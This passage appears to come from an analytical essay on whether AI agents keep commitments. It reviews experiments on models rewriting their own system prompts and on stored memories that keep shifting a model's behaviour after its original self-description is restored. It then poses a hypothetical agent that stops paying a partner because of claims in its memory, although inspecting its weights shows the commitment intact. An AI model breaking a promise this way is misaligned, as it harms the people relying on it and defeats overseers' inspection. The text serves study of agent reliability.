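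Values that a model writes for itself seem steadier. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models an empty system prompt and tools to rewrite and test it until they chose to stop. Over 54 runs, the wording kept changing, but honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six models, even in a GPT-4o run that reached 101 versions. Written values may drift towards what the weights already favour, which would explain the contrast with Liang's results. Stroganov's models started with an empty prompt, so their first drafts probably reflected their training, whereas Liang's agents started with someone else's values. Neither study shows how a value trained into the weights would fare. Stroganov also measured only the content of the prompts, which may differ from how the models would behave.

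The models differed greatly in how long they kept changing themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 declared itself finished in every run, usually after one to three versions, while GPT-4o did so in only 11% of its runs. Each new round of self-modification could make an earlier promise lapse, so an agent that stops changing itself is safer to make agreements with.

### Different behaviour from the same weights

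An agent can also go back on its change without touching its weights. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) divides a long-running agent into five layers that can change: pretraining, later safety and instruction training, the agent's written description of itself, its stored memories, and any further changes to its weights. The written description is easy to read and restore, but it is harder to tell how memories will affect behaviour, and harder still to tell how weights will.

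In a small experiment, Tallam gave GPT-4.1 mini a description of itself as careful and open about uncertainty, then replaced it with one that called for quick, decisive answers. The model also stored memories of a user who repeatedly asked for speed and few caveats. Finally, Tallam restored the careful description but kept the memories. Another model rated how strongly the answers showed the decisive style, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the new description, still 7.0 with the memories added, and 5.4 after Tallam restored the original. The share of the shift that remained was

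(5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The experiment never changed the model's weights. It covered only five tasks and had no group that combined the careful description with the same memories from the start, so it can't show that the temporary description had a lasting effect. The model may simply have been responding to memories that this user liked quick answers.

Even that simpler explanation is a problem for a promise. Suppose the agent with the profit-sharing promise kept a note in its memory that Alice had cheated other partners, or that its operator wanted all payments delayed. It might then stop paying her even though its weights hadn't changed since she last saw them. The agent could have picked up the claim in good faith from a document or another user. An inspector who checked only the weights would find the commitment intact. To trust the agent, Alice would also need to know what it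 reads and remembers, or have evidence that it keeps the promise under a wide range of prompts and memories, including ones that give it an excuse not to.
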